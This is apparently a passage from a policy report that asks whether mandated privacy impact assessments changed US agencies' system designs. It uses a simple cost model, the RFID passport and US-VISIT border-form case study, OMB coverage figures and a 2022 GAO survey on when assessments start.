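# Do mandated impact assessments change what organizations build, and what follows for AI

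## What an impact assessment is and how it could change a design

An impact assessment is a written study of a planned system or project that covers the harms it may cause, ways to reduce them, and alternatives to the plan. It is meant to inform a decision, so it has to come before the decision is final. Governments require these studies for highways and dams, for databases of personal records and, more recently, for artificial intelligence.

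The usual impact assessment for databases is the privacy impact assessment (PIA), a study of how a system will handle personal information. EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*, an overview by a Washington privacy group, traces the practice back to at least the 1990s. New York's Public Service Commission was among the first regulators to require a PIA, in 1991, and the Internal Revenue Service published its first in 1996. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 made PIAs a general duty of US federal agencies. That duty still stands, and *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, lists it among the laws that apply when agencies use AI on personal data.

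Supporters of the 2002 law expected it to change what agencies built. The Senate report on the bill argued that online government need not erode privacy if agencies dealt with the problem "when first designing systems". But the law also leaves room for paper compliance, in which an agency writes every required document and then builds the system it would have built anyway.

The answer now matters beyond privacy because lawmakers have begun to ask for similar documents from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier risk assessment is a developer's study, done before or while a model is in use, of whether the model could cause or enable severe harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

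### What section 208 requires

The statute is short, and Congress left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Nine months later, OMB's director set out the rules for agencies in a memorandum, *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003), which also reprints the statute.

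An agency must conduct a PIA before it develops or buys information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates identifiable information about members of the public. Such information includes names, Social Security numbers and combinations of details that the agency intends to use to identify someone. The agency must also conduct a PIA before it starts a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more people outside the government. An existing system needs one when a change to it creates new privacy risks. Bolten's examples include moving paper files into a database, merging databases, adding health or financial details, and systematically adding data bought from commercial sources. Occasional lookups in a commercial database do not require one. National security systems are exempt, as are systems that hold data only on government staff and contractors.

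As for contents, the statute lists seven items. A PIA must cover:

- what information the agency will collect
- why it is collecting it
- how it intends to use it
- with whom it will share it
- what notice or chance to consent people will get
- how the agency will secure the information
- whether the system falls under the record-keeping rules of the Privacy Act of 1974

An agency can answer all seven by describing the system it already plans to build, without comparing it with a different system.

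Under Bolten's memorandum, every PIA must also identify the choices the agency made about the system "as a result of performing the PIA". A PIA written during development should also evaluate the threats to privacy that arise under each of the seven items. For major information systems, meaning those that are costly, risky or important to the agency's mission, the PIA should analyze alternatives to the design, measures to mitigate the risks of each alternative, and the rationale for the final choice. For a simple database with routine contents, a checklist or template is enough. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) describes the analysis of alternatives and the rationale as mandatory for PIAs in general, but the memorandum reserves the full analysis for major systems and uses the word "should" rather than "must". Agencies can therefore most easily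 leave out the contents that are most likely to affect a design.

The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews the PIA. Bolten added that the reviewer must approve the document and cannot be the official buying the system or the one who conducted the assessment. After the review, the agency publishes the PIA "if practicable", on its website or elsewhere. It may withhold all or part of a PIA for security reasons or to protect sensitive information, which in Bolten's reading includes law enforcement efforts and competitive business interests. The agency gives OMB a copy for every system it requests funding for.

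The statute's text requires all of this before the agency develops or buys anything. In the memorandum, OMB tells agencies to start the PIA when they start developing the system. An early PIA may need an update before deployment, since questions such as how long to keep the data may have no answer at the concept stage. OMB repeated the point about timing in its 2016 Circular A-130, which told each agency's senior privacy official to begin reviewing risks at the earliest planning stages and to continue for as long as the agency holds the information.

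### Procedural duties and rules about outcomes

Congress roughly modeled the PIA on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), as Bamberger and Mulligan note. NEPA requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement (EIS) before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment.

Section 208 requires an agency to study and document its decision but does not dictate what it decides. Within weeks of the law's passage, privacy consultant Robert Gellman pointed out in Nextgov's *Are e-gov act's privacy reviews a hollow demand?* (2003) that an agency need not respond to the findings of its own PIA or formally take them into account. Once it has completed the assessment, published it if practicable and sent OMB a copy, it is "free to continue doing what it wants". Bolten's later memorandum added the duty to report choices made because of the PIA, but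 an agency that made no such choices can presumably comply by saying so.

A rule about outcomes limits the system itself, and the same memorandum contains one. Agencies may not use persistent cookies or similar technology to track visitors to their websites unless the agency head or a senior delegate approves it for a compelling need and the site discloses it. An auditor can check compliance with that rule by looking at the website, whereas checking the PIA duty means looking through the agency's records. Circular A-130 falls between the two. It instructs agencies to reduce privacy risks "to an acceptable level", but the agency judges what is acceptable.

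There is a decent case for the procedural approach. Lawmakers can ban a specific tracking technology because they know what it is and where it will be used, but they cannot write one design rule that suits a student loan database, a border checkpoint and whatever an agency will want to buy in ten years. The agency knows its own system, so the law requires it to consider privacy and leaves the conclusion open. Gellman welcomed the requirement for a different reason, that PIAs can help an agency deal with privacy constructively if it "embraces the spirit of the law", but faulted the law for letting agencies ignore their own findings. The approach is weaker for agencies that don't embrace that spirit. Privacy is a secondary aim for a department whose job is to catch smugglers or collect taxes, and it often conflicts with the primary one. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that process requirements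 alone are poorly suited to this situation.

### Three ways a document could change a system

The simplest way an assessment can change a design is by helping someone find a problem nobody had seen. Bolten's guidance requires agencies to follow information from collection to destruction, and calls for program staff to work with specialists in technology, security, records and privacy. Suppose a benefits office is planning a database of applicants and has never discussed when to delete the files of people it turns down. Whoever fills in that part of the PIA discovers there is no answer, and the office adds a deletion date without anyone having to be persuaded. This only works on oversights, though, because an office that wants to keep the files forever can say so in the PIA and still keep them.

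Often somebody inside the organization already knows about the problem but lacks the authority to act on it. A mandatory assessment gives that person a role. A privacy officer, for example, gets to see the plans, can ask questions that the project manager must answer in writing, and may be able to delay approval. How much this helps depends on who the specialist is and whom they report to.

Publishing a PIA on a public website opens the agency to outside scrutiny. Journalists, advocacy groups and members of Congress can object to specific points in it, and the copy sent to OMB goes to the office that reviews the agency's budget request. An agency that cares little about a privacy risk may still want to avoid a hostile hearing. But Section 208 provides no stage for public comment while the agency prepares the PIA, and Bamberger and Mulligan expect comments on a well-developed program to produce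 "revisions on the margins" rather than a switch to a different technology.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration made for this report. It rests on no data, and the numbers serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose an assessment has turned up a problem, and the organization must decide whether to change the design. It makes the change only if

wH + P > C(t)

H is the total harm, across everyone affected, that the change would avoid. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the organization cares about that harm when it decides. P is the outside penalty for leaving the design unchanged, such as bad press, a lost appropriation or a court order. C(t) is the cost of making the change at time t, which rises as the project goes on.

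Let H = 100, w = 0.1 and P = 5. The left side is 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15. While the system is still a set of drawings, the change costs 8, and the organization makes it. After purchase, the same change costs 40, and the organization does not make it. The harm is 100 in both cases, so for everyone taken together the change would be worth making even at a cost of 40.

At the design stage, this organization would make the change without outside pressure once it knew about the problem, because wH alone is 10 and the change costs 8. After purchase, it would also need an internal specialist to push w from 0.1 to above 0.35, or outsiders to push P from 5 to above 30. The assumption that C(t) rises is plausible. Bamberger and Mulligan cite a 2007 GAO warning about ADVISE, a data-mining tool that the Department of Homeland Security had developed without assessing its privacy risks. GAO warned that adding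 the missing controls later could mean "costly and potentially duplicative retrofitting".

Now add a penalty of 50 for having no PIA, and suppose that writing one costs 2. After purchase the organization has four options, with these total costs:

| | Leave the design | Change the design |
|---|---|---|
| Write the PIA | 15 + 2 = 17 | 40 + 2 = 42 |
| Write no PIA | 15 + 50 = 65 | 40 + 50 = 90 |

The penalty gives the organization a strong reason to write the document but no reason to change the design. In each row, the organization pays the same extra amount whether or not it changes the system, so the amount cancels and the comparison is still 15 against 40. The cheapest option is to write the PIA and leave the system as it is, which is paper compliance. That would still be true if the penalty were 5,000. If the 50 were instead a fine for the harmful design itself, it would be part of P,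 the left side would rise from 15 to 65, and the organization would make the change even after purchase.

A penalty for a missing document can still affect the design indirectly. The inequality applies only once someone has found a problem, and an organization that has to write a PIA may find problems it would otherwise have missed. If the penalty also forces the organization to do this work before purchase, it finds them while the change costs 8. But the penalty won't change the decision of an organization that already knows about the problem and has chosen to accept it.

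### What the evidence would have to show

People who ask whether privacy impact assessments work tend to conflate three questions: whether the agency did the assessment, whether the assessment was good, and whether the design changed.

OMB chose to measure the first question, which anyone with a list of systems and a list of PIAs can answer. Its *FY 2005 Report to Congress on Implementation of The E-Government Act* describes a quarterly scorecard on which an agency could keep its green rating only if it had conducted and posted PIAs for at least 90 percent of the systems that needed them. Fifteen of 26 agencies met that mark, which an agency could do without changing any system.

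Judging the quality of PIAs requires reading them and checking whether they name real threats and consider real alternatives. GAO did some of this in 2005 for a handful of data-mining projects and, according to Bamberger and Mulligan, found that the PIAs of three agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service, did not adequately address what the statute required. A bad PIA is a reason to doubt that the assessment influenced anything, but a good one is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because an agency can analyze a risk thoroughly and then accept it.

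Whether the design changed is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a comparison with the system the agency would have built without an assessment. The PIA is poor evidence of the difference. In the section on choices made because of the PIA, an agency has good reason to list safeguards it had already chosen, which overstates the effect. The PIA can also understate the effect, because an engineer who knows that one is coming may drop a bad idea before anyone writes it down, and the document then shows no change.

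A border program abandoned in 2007 shows how hard this is. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to track foreign visitors with radio tags in their border forms, and Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process "greatly facilitated" the scrutiny that ended the plan. They may be right, but GAO had reported a month before the plan was dropped that the technology could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the same one who had entered, which was one of its main purposes. A program with that defect might well have ended without a PIA. In its latest public consultation, a notice in the Federal Register (2024), OMB asked eleven questions about how to make PIAs more effective but did not ask for cases in which a PIA had changed a system.

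To test whether assessments change designs, researchers could compare similar systems with and without a serious assessment, the same organizations before and after a duty took effect, or companies just above and just below the size at which a law applies. None of these comparisons is conclusive, because an agency that assesses its systems carefully may have staff who would have protected privacy without a PIA. Still, comparing two agencies that set out to use the same technology, one with a thorough PIA and one with a thin one, reveals more about design than any count of documents.

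## Two agencies, one technology: radio chips in passports and border forms

Bamberger and Mulligan's 2008 study compared two departments that wanted to use radio chips in the early 2000s. The State Department wanted to put them in US passports, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted to put them in the paper forms that foreign visitors carry. Both departments worked under section 208 and the same OMB guidance, and nobody outside closely supervised their PIAs. State published a PIA of less than two pages, while Homeland Security published dozens of pages and won praise for them. But only the passport's design demonstrably changed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than it looks.

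### Radio chips and skimming

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) stores data on a small chip connected to an antenna. The chips in both projects were passive, meaning they had no battery. A reader sends out a radio signal, and the chip uses the signal's energy to send back its data. The chip doesn't have to touch the reader, so the document can stay in its holder's pocket.

This makes skimming possible, meaning that someone with a reader can collect the data on a chip without the holder's knowledge. A related risk is eavesdropping, in which someone intercepts the exchange while a border officer's equipment reads the chip. Officials and critics disagreed about how close a skimmer would have to get. The State Department gave the passport chip's range as about four inches. *Naked Data* (2004), a white paper that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) based on State Department documents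 it had obtained, cited a press article for a test at 30 feet. In later comments to the department, the ACLU cited the same article for a range of 30 meters.

The harm depends on what the chip holds. The passport chip would carry everything on the data page, including the holder's name, date and place of birth, and photograph. An identity thief could use all of that, but a kidnapper abroad would only need to learn which people in a crowd were American. The plans included a digital signature, a code that reveals whether anyone has altered the data. It doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying the data.

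### What the State Department knew

*Innovation by Policy* (Bronk, 2007) traces the electronic passport, or e-Passport, to December 2001, when a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes. He was traveling on a British passport, and British citizens could fly to the United States without a visa. Congress kept visa-free travel but required passports with a chip and a biometric, a physical trait such as a face that a computer can match to the holder. Bronk, a former consular officer, argues that Congress ordered a technology that did not yet exist. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, developed the detailed standard behind closed doors.

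State Department staff were discussing skimming by January 2003, according to internal documents that Bamberger and Mulligan cite. The ACLU white paper covers the rest of that year. In May, a technical report recommended encrypting the data. By August, a task force's agenda included using text printed inside the passport as a key to the chip, so that nobody could read the chip without first seeing the page. That same month Frank Moss, a department official, drafted a memo opposing encryption, PINs and any other lock. He saw "little risk" because the data were already printed in the passport, and he wanted travelers to be able to use automated border gates. In September, Germany led several countries in objecting, and Canada said it could not support doing nothing about skimming. The United States would not agree to a mandatory lock, so the group made it optional.

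The State Department completed its privacy impact assessment (PIA) in 2004 but released it only after publishing the proposed rule for the new passport. Bamberger and Mulligan found that the seven-paragraph document did not mention RFID, any privacy risk the technology might create, or any alternatives. They suspect that the department never conducted a full PIA, or did so only after developing the system.

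The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wrote to the Secretary of State about the PIA in May 2007. Fourteen months later, CDT's vice president, Ari Schwartz, told a Senate committee that the group had never received a reply (Schwartz, 2008, *Testimony of Ari Schwartz*). He said most of State's PIAs were one or two pages long. One of them, for a consular database, named several outside agencies with access but left out Homeland Security.

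The State Department already knew about skimming and had judged the risk acceptable, so a fuller PIA would not have alerted it to the problem. But a fuller PIA might have forced the department to defend that judgment in public before settling on a design.

### What changed the passport

In February 2005 the State Department published its proposed rule, *Electronic Passport*. It gave three reasons for leaving the data unencrypted: the same information was printed in the passport, encrypted data would take longer to read, and encryption would require more coordination with other countries.

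In this proposal, the department explained skimming and eavesdropping, called both difficult, and said it intended to add an anti-skimming feature before it issued the first passport. Bamberger and Mulligan are therefore a little unfair when they write that the proposal failed to address the risks to passport holders. SecurityInfoWatch's *State Department Promises to Prevent 'Skimming' of Passport Data* reported that an official had promised protective measures shortly after the ACLU's white paper appeared the previous November. Outside criticism had apparently begun to influence the department before it formally asked for comments.

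In February 2005, State also ordered tests of the passport's vulnerability to skimming, two years after its staff first discussed the problem. The public then had 45 days to comment on the proposal. The department received 2,335 comments, of which 98.5 percent were negative and 2,019 mainly concerned security or privacy. One submission, the World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2005), argued that State lacked the legal authority to issue the passports. By July the department, under pressure from privacy advocates, was considering more protection, according to RFID Journal's *Passport to Success* (2005).

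The final rule, also titled the State Department's *Electronic Passport* (2005), came out in October:

| | Proposed, February 2005 | Final, October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding against skimming | Promised, but not specified | Material in the front cover and spine |
| Access to the chip | No lock | Reader needs a code printed inside the passport |
| Radio exchange with the reader | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
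| Data stored on the chip | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| Type of chip | Contactless | Contactless |

The lock is called Basic Access Control. A border officer opens the passport, the reader scans a line of printed text, and the equipment uses that text to derive the code that unlocks the chip. State had argued that the data needed no protection because anyone could see it on the page. With the lock, a person has to see the page to read the chip. The task force had essentially the same idea on its agenda in August 2003, and State rejected it that October.

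The department said it was responding to the comments and had chosen the shielding based on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A less noticed factor was that an ICAO working group had recently adopted Basic Access Control as a best practice. In Fox News' *White House against security measures for electronic passports*, Moss had objected that encrypting the data "flies in the face of global interoperability", meaning that other countries might be unable to read US passports. That objection was much weaker against a method that ICAO itself recommended. In the terms of the simple model above, two thousand hostile comments raised P, the outside penalty for leaving the design alone, while ICAO's decision lowered C, the cost of changing it. It is unclear which mattered more, but the PIA contributed to neither.

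The public was able to comment because State had to amend the passport regulations, and agencies generally have to invite comments when they change a regulation. Section 208 did not require this, since it has no comment stage.

Outside pressure also had limits. Some commenters wanted a contact chip, which works only when it touches the reader and so can't be skimmed from a distance. State replied that ICAO had ruled out contact chips, and that repeatedly inserting a passport into a reader over ten years would wear it out. Both points may be right, but the department made them only after choosing its design. Bamberger and Mulligan criticize State for not asking at the outset whether RFID was the right technology, given what it would take to protect. Government tests from 2004 gave reason to ask. Readers had 27 to 43 percent less success with the chips than with the two lines of printed text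 already in every passport, according to EPIC's *E-Passports Less Reliable Than Traditional Passports* (2006).

Bamberger and Mulligan say the rollout slipped by a year, which fits State's first schedule. State hoped to issue some passports in December 2004, according to RFID Journal's *U.S. Tests E-Passports*, and began limited production on December 30, 2005, according to SFLCN's *Department of State begins issuance of an Electronic Passport*. But by February 2005, before anyone could comment on the proposal, the target had already moved to mid-2005. The comments can therefore explain at most about half of the delay. State also used part of that time for a field test, issuing about 250 passports to airline crews, as The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported.

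Waiting longer to add security could have been far more expensive. *Another view*, a March 2005 opinion piece in Route Fifty, warned that adding it later would mean re-engineering a worldwide system of readers. State made its changes late, but before it issued the passports to the general public.

### The border form

US-VISIT was Homeland Security's system for recording when foreign visitors entered and left the country. It began operating at 115 airports and 14 seaports in January 2004. Recording departures by land was harder, and the department proposed putting a passive RFID tag in the arrival and departure form that visitors carry. The tag would hold only an identifying number. The visitor's name and other details would stay in the US-VISIT database, where someone skimming the tag couldn't reach them.

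This is better for privacy than an unprotected passport chip, but it does not prevent tracking, because a number that never changes lets someone recognize the same person again. Such numbers later proved easy to collect from passport cards, which US citizens can carry instead of a passport book on some trips. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Chips in official IDs raise privacy fears* describes a man who drove around San Francisco with a $190 reader from eBay and picked up the serial numbers of two pedestrians' cards within 20 minutes.

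Bamberger and Mulligan put the combined length of the two US-VISIT PIAs at 48 pages in one place, but in another they list them as 8 and 33 pages, which makes 41. Either total is more than twenty times the length of State's PIA. The US-VISIT PIAs explained the system's architecture, where data would flow and who could see it, and used charts to set out threats and countermeasures. Homeland Security did not have to write them, because OMB let agencies decide whether to extend PIAs to systems about foreigners. State had to write one for the passport, which holds the data of US citizens.

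Even so, the first PIA was late. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had written the E-Government Act, publicly criticized Homeland Security for not having produced one. The PIA appeared the next month, as the system was going live. At a hearing that February, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy in the Hands of the Government* (2004), two witnesses praised the PIA's quality but criticized its timing. One of them, James Dempsey of CDT, said it would have been "far more meaningful" before implementation.

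After publishing that PIA, the department's privacy officer invited privacy and immigration groups to meet the US-VISIT team. The groups asked how visitors could correct errors in their records and how long the department would keep the data. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, later PIAs and the final design reflected the concerns such groups raised. Their source is Dempsey's testimony, but he could report only that the department had promised to address the concerns.

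Whether the PIAs produced the number-only tag is also doubtful. Both date from 2004, and the public notice describing the tag came out in July 2005. A simpler explanation for the difference between the two designs is who had to read them. Border officers in other countries must be able to read a US passport without access to a US database, so the data have to be on the chip. Only US officers needed to read the tag in the form, and they could look up the number. State therefore had the harder privacy problem, even though both departments used the same basic technology.

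### Why Homeland Security wrote better PIAs

Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations and give the most weight to the privacy officer. Congress created the post in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the first statute to require a federal agency to have a privacy officer. In April 2003 Secretary Tom Ridge appointed Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who had held similar jobs at the Commerce Department and at DoubleClick, an online advertising company. She reported directly to Ridge and belonged to his senior leadership team.

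O'Connor Kelly took the statute's mention of an annual report to Congress to mean that she could address Congress without clearance from Ridge or OMB. Bamberger and Mulligan write that she kept both the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs, although her annual report went through a review. Her access to Congress and the press also gave her leverage with colleagues, who knew that she could draw outside attention to a problem. At State, responsibility for privacy fell to the assistant secretary for administration, who also had to run the whole department's administration. The specialists below him had experience but ranked far below O'Connor Kelly.

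The second explanation is her staff. She hired lawyers, technologists and people who had worked on privacy at the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and a private certification program. In other agencies, privacy offices had typically grown out of units that process requests for records. She also wanted privacy officers inside the operating divisions, and US-VISIT had its own. At the House hearing she explained that the office planning a system had to write the first draft of its PIA, so that its managers would have to think about privacy from the start. Bamberger and Mulligan think this arrangement suited PIAs because privacy risks often come from technical choices that a lawyer alone would miss.

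Finally, an outside advisory committee met quarterly, set its own agenda and questioned officials from across the department. Its members came mostly from business and universities, and only one was a privacy advocate. Bamberger and Mulligan draw here on psychological research on accountability, which finds that people who must explain a decision to an audience whose views they don't know tend to prepare for objections and are more willing to revise their first impressions.

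### Problems with these explanations

All three conditions held at Homeland Security, and none held at State. With only two cases, we can't tell which conditions mattered, or whether something else did. Homeland Security was also new, so O'Connor Kelly could help shape its routines rather than have to change old ones, and a senator was pressing it about this system. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge the department's newness and call their lessons tentative. They also note that their recommendations conflict, since a privacy officer who works closely with a project team is less independent of it.

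The advisory committee can't explain why the two PIAs that Bamberger and Mulligan cite were good. Homeland Security set up the committee in 2004 but did not announce its members until February 2005, after the department had written both PIAs. The committee may have influenced the tag project afterward.

The explanation based on the privacy officer has a different weakness, the department's uneven record. ADVISE, the data-mining tool with no privacy assessment, also belonged to Homeland Security, and according to OMB, 76 percent of the department's covered systems had no compliant PIA in 2006. O'Connor Kelly had left by then, so the figure might instead mean that much had depended on her. But in August 2003, four months after she started, Moss wrote in his memo on the passport chip that Homeland Security "concurs" with leaving the data unencrypted. It is unclear whether anyone had consulted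 her office.

The assistant secretary's post at State, the department's senior privacy job, fell vacant in May 2005 and stayed vacant for more than a year. The department adopted the passport's lock and shielding during that time, without a powerful privacy officer, though one might have won those protections two years earlier.

O'Connor Kelly was also one of the study's main sources. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed her by telephone in June 2007, and they rely on that interview for much of what they report about her independence and the value of her staff and the committee. They name no interviewee from State. Sally Katzen, who had overseen federal privacy policy in the Clinton administration, also praised O'Connor Kelly's work at the 2004 hearing. But Katzen added that an outsider could not know how much influence O'Connor Kelly would have when a program office wanted something she advised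 against.

The end of the tag project doesn't show whether the PIA process made a difference either. When Secretary Michael Chertoff abandoned the project in February 2007, he said it could not meet its main objective, tracking whether visitors had left. GAO had also found reliability problems in tests at five border crossings. Bamberger and Mulligan credit the PIA process only in a footnote, where they state this as their belief and cite no document or interview to support it. In the same sentence they also credit the advisory committee, Congress and the public.

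The House hearing provides the most direct evidence on whether O'Connor Kelly's PIAs changed anything. Representative Steve Chabot asked her whether preparing them had led the department to reconsider any proposed regulation or pursue an alternative. She described who drafts a PIA and whom they consult, said that a good one takes a lot of staff time, and added that the process forces analysis "at the earliest possible stages". She gave no example of a regulation or system that had changed. She had been in the job for only ten months, and Chabot had asked several questions at once, so she may have had examples she didn't mention. But Bamberger and Mulligan, writing four years later, do not document one either.

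## How often assessments are done, and how early

O'Connor Kelly's answer to Chabot assumed that the office planning a system starts the PIA early. A PIA can't influence a system's design if the agency skips it or begins it after the design is settled. OMB's early figures mainly show how many systems had a PIA. The best evidence on timing is a 2022 GAO survey.

### The fiscal 2006 figures

OMB's *FY 2006 Report to Congress* was the first of its annual reports on government-wide information security to include privacy figures (OMB, 2007). Agencies reported that 84 percent of the systems that needed a PIA had a complete and current one, against a goal of 90 percent, four years after Congress passed the law.

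The gaps were concentrated in a few agencies. Homeland Security had no complete PIA for 76 percent of its covered systems, and Defense had none for 63 percent. Together they were missing 231 PIAs. Bamberger and Mulligan also list the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (52 percent), the Environmental Protection Agency (50 percent, but only three of six systems) and the Office of Personnel Management (43 percent) among the laggards.

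The table gives the figures for seven agencies. The last column shows how complete each agency's inspector general (its internal auditor) judged the agency's inventory of major information systems to be.

| Agency | Systems needing a PIA | Systems with a complete PIA | Share | Inventory complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 143 | 34 | 24% | 96–100% |
| Defense | 195 | 73 | 37% | 0–50% |
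| Environmental Protection Agency | 6 | 3 | 50% | 96–100% |
| Treasury | 135 | 123 | 91% | 51–70% |
| Health and Human Services | 158 | 158 | 100% | 96–100% |
| Agriculture | 88 | 112 | 127% | Unable to answer |
| State | 39 | 59 | 151% | 0–50% |

### Why the percentages mislead

State reported PIAs for 59 systems when only 39 needed one. OMB explained in a footnote that some agencies treated the PIA as two steps, first reviewing the information in every system and then doing a full PIA where the law required it. An agency that counted the first reviews as PIAs could score above 100 percent. Bamberger and Mulligan found a score of 254 percent at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. State and Agriculture alone reported 44 more PIAs than they needed. If OMB pooled the agencies' totals to get its 84 percent, each of those extra PIAs offset a missing one elsewhere.

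The number of systems that need a PIA is also unreliable. The State Department's inspector general judged that the department had listed at most half of its major systems, so nobody could know how many needed a PIA. Health and Human Services counted all 158 of its systems as needing one, although it reported that only 83 held identifiable information. Its perfect score may reflect diligence, but it isn't comparable with other agencies' scores.

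OMB was also inconsistent about what it counted. The text of its report describes the 84 percent as systems with *publicly posted* PIAs, but the agency tables count PIAs that are "complete and current". The difference matters at the State Department, where Bamberger and Mulligan found that the department had not posted half of the PIAs listed on its website.

Homeland Security's score was the worst of the large departments, but it is probably the most accurate. GAO's *DHS Privacy Office* (2007) reports that from January 2006 the owner of every system had to fill in a privacy threshold analysis, a form with six basic questions about the system and whether it held personal information. The privacy office then decided whether the system needed a full PIA. In fiscal 2005 the department had identified 46 systems that needed one. It identified 143 in fiscal 2006 and expected to identify 188 in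 fiscal 2007. If it had still identified only 46 in fiscal 2006, the same 34 PIAs would have given it a score of 74 percent instead of 24. A low score can therefore mean either that an agency ignores the law or that it has started taking the law seriously.

Even a perfect and accurate coverage score would show little about design, because it means only that an agency has described all of its systems, including the intrusive ones. GAO's *Privacy* (2008) compared section 208 with the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies only to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. Section 208 covers more systems, but it lacks the Privacy Act's specific constraints on how agencies collect, keep and share information.

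### What 24 agencies told GAO

GAO's *Privacy* (2022) surveyed the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 and asked directly about timing. All 24 responded. GAO tested a draft of the questions on three federal privacy professionals, then sent the survey to the officials who run each agency's privacy program day to day. It also read the agencies' policies and interviewed privacy experts from smaller federal agencies and from research and advocacy groups.

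On paper the agencies did well. All 24 had policies and procedures for conducting PIAs. The officials gave a less tidy picture of what happened in practice:

| Question | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do PIAs start early enough to affect decisions about data and design? | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Do privacy officials learn of every system that may need a PIA? | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Can they hold staff accountable for timely PIAs? | 11 | 12 | 1 |
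| Does the agency update PIAs often enough? | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Do outside bodies hold the agency accountable for timely PIAs? | 13 | 6 | 4 |

One agency didn't know the answer to the last question.

In the same survey, 20 of the 24 agencies said that PIAs were generally beneficial for system design. This seems odd, because only six said they always start PIAs early enough to help. The other 18 said they only sometimes do, and at least 14 of those 18 must also have said that PIAs help design.

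Part of the explanation is how GAO worded its questions. "Affecting system design" is GAO's summary, but in the survey it asked about "ensuring that privacy considerations are taken into account" in design, and whether the benefits of PIAs for that purpose outweighed their limitations. An agency that discussed privacy but changed nothing could honestly say yes. The only possible answers to the question on timing were "always", "sometimes", "never" and "don't know", so "sometimes" could mean anywhere from one system in twenty to nineteen in twenty.

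The answers are also consistent if late PIAs produce small changes. In the simple model above, an organization makes a change when it costs less than 15. After purchase, the agency would not make a redesign that costs 40, but it may still delete records sooner or limit which employees can open a file, if those changes cost less than 15. A privacy official who wins several such changes a year would reasonably say that PIAs help with design, even if the official never had a say in whether the agency should collect the data.

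The 20 favorable answers are weak evidence of changed systems because they came from officials who run the PIA process and have reason to speak well of it. Their admission that PIAs often start late is more convincing because it reflects badly on their own agencies. Still, an official who says that program offices start PIAs too late is also making a case for more staff and authority, and 21 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they lacked the resources for privacy work. But the outside experts agreed about timing. They told GAO it was "not rare" for a PIA to begin after the significant decisions, in which case it generally described the program as it was.

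The survey shows that late PIAs are a widespread problem in large agencies. It doesn't show how many systems changed, because GAO did not ask for a count. Agencies could explain their answers in writing, but GAO published only a few unattributed examples and withheld the rest, partly to protect the agencies' identities.

### When a PIA starts

A PIA could do a different amount of good at each of the six steps in the benefits office's project to build a database of applicants.

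1. **Design.** The office decides what to ask applicants, how long to keep the answers and who may see them. Changing any of this means editing a plan. OMB tells agencies to start the PIA here, but the privacy office may not know that the project exists.
2. **Budget.** The agency asks for money. For major systems, the form that agencies sent to OMB in 2007 asked whether the system had a PIA and whether the public could read it.
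3. **Purchase.** The agency signs a contract, and the vendor builds what the contract describes. Section 208 requires the PIA before this step.
4. **Authorization to operate.** An official reviews the system's security and formally allows it to run. The software is mostly or wholly finished.
5. **Use.** Staff enter real applicants' data, and other offices begin to rely on the system.
6. **Later change.** The agency merges the database with another one or finds a new use for it. Under OMB's rules, a change that creates new privacy risks calls for a PIA.

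The law is meant to prompt a PIA at the first step, but in practice the fourth step often prompts it. One agency told GAO in 2022 that it typically starts a PIA at least 90 days before authorization, and sometimes later if it needs the system quickly. Homeland Security officials estimated in 2007 that a PIA took about six months to write and approve. If other agencies work at a similar pace, 90 days is too short to finish the document, let alone redesign the system in response. Another agency said it often completed PIAs after the system was mostly or wholly built.

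Agencies have a practical reason to use authorization as the trigger, because it is a formal step and someone keeps a list of the systems that must pass it. Design begins with conversations in a program office, which give a privacy officer nothing to check. Homeland Security made the PTA part of its authorization process for this reason, and GAO found that this helped the department identify systems holding personal information. Tying a PIA to authorization makes it harder to skip, but can also make it easier to leave until the end.

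Checking at the budget stage is more promising because it happens before the purchase. Privacy officials at Homeland Security told GAO that the threat of losing funds had encouraged the department's divisions to do their PIAs. But the budget form covered only major systems, and it recorded only whether a PIA existed, not what the agency learned from it. Fifteen years later, by GAO's ratings, 16 of the 24 agencies had fully established a process for their senior privacy official to review technology budgets, while Housing and Urban Development and Labor had none. Only 12 agencies had fully defined privacy officials' role in authorization, and Labor acknowledged that its senior privacy official played no part in it.

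A shortage of staff can delay a PIA even when the program office starts on time. Homeland Security published 25 PIAs in fiscal 2006. At that rate, the 188 it expected to need would have taken seven and a half years. GAO recommended appointing privacy officers in more of the department's divisions. Eleven divisions had published PIAs, and the three with privacy officers produced 57 percent of them. This suggests that the officers helped, but those three divisions may also have had more systems that needed a PIA, or managers who already cared about privacy.

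### Systems that slip past

Tying PIAs to authorization also means that a system that never goes through authorization may never get a PIA. Five agencies told GAO in 2022 that they could miss systems this way, citing cloud services and existing technology put to a new use. An office can sign up for an online service without installing anything. It can also start using a tool that was reviewed years ago for a new purpose without anyone thinking of it as a new system, even though the new purpose may create the risk.

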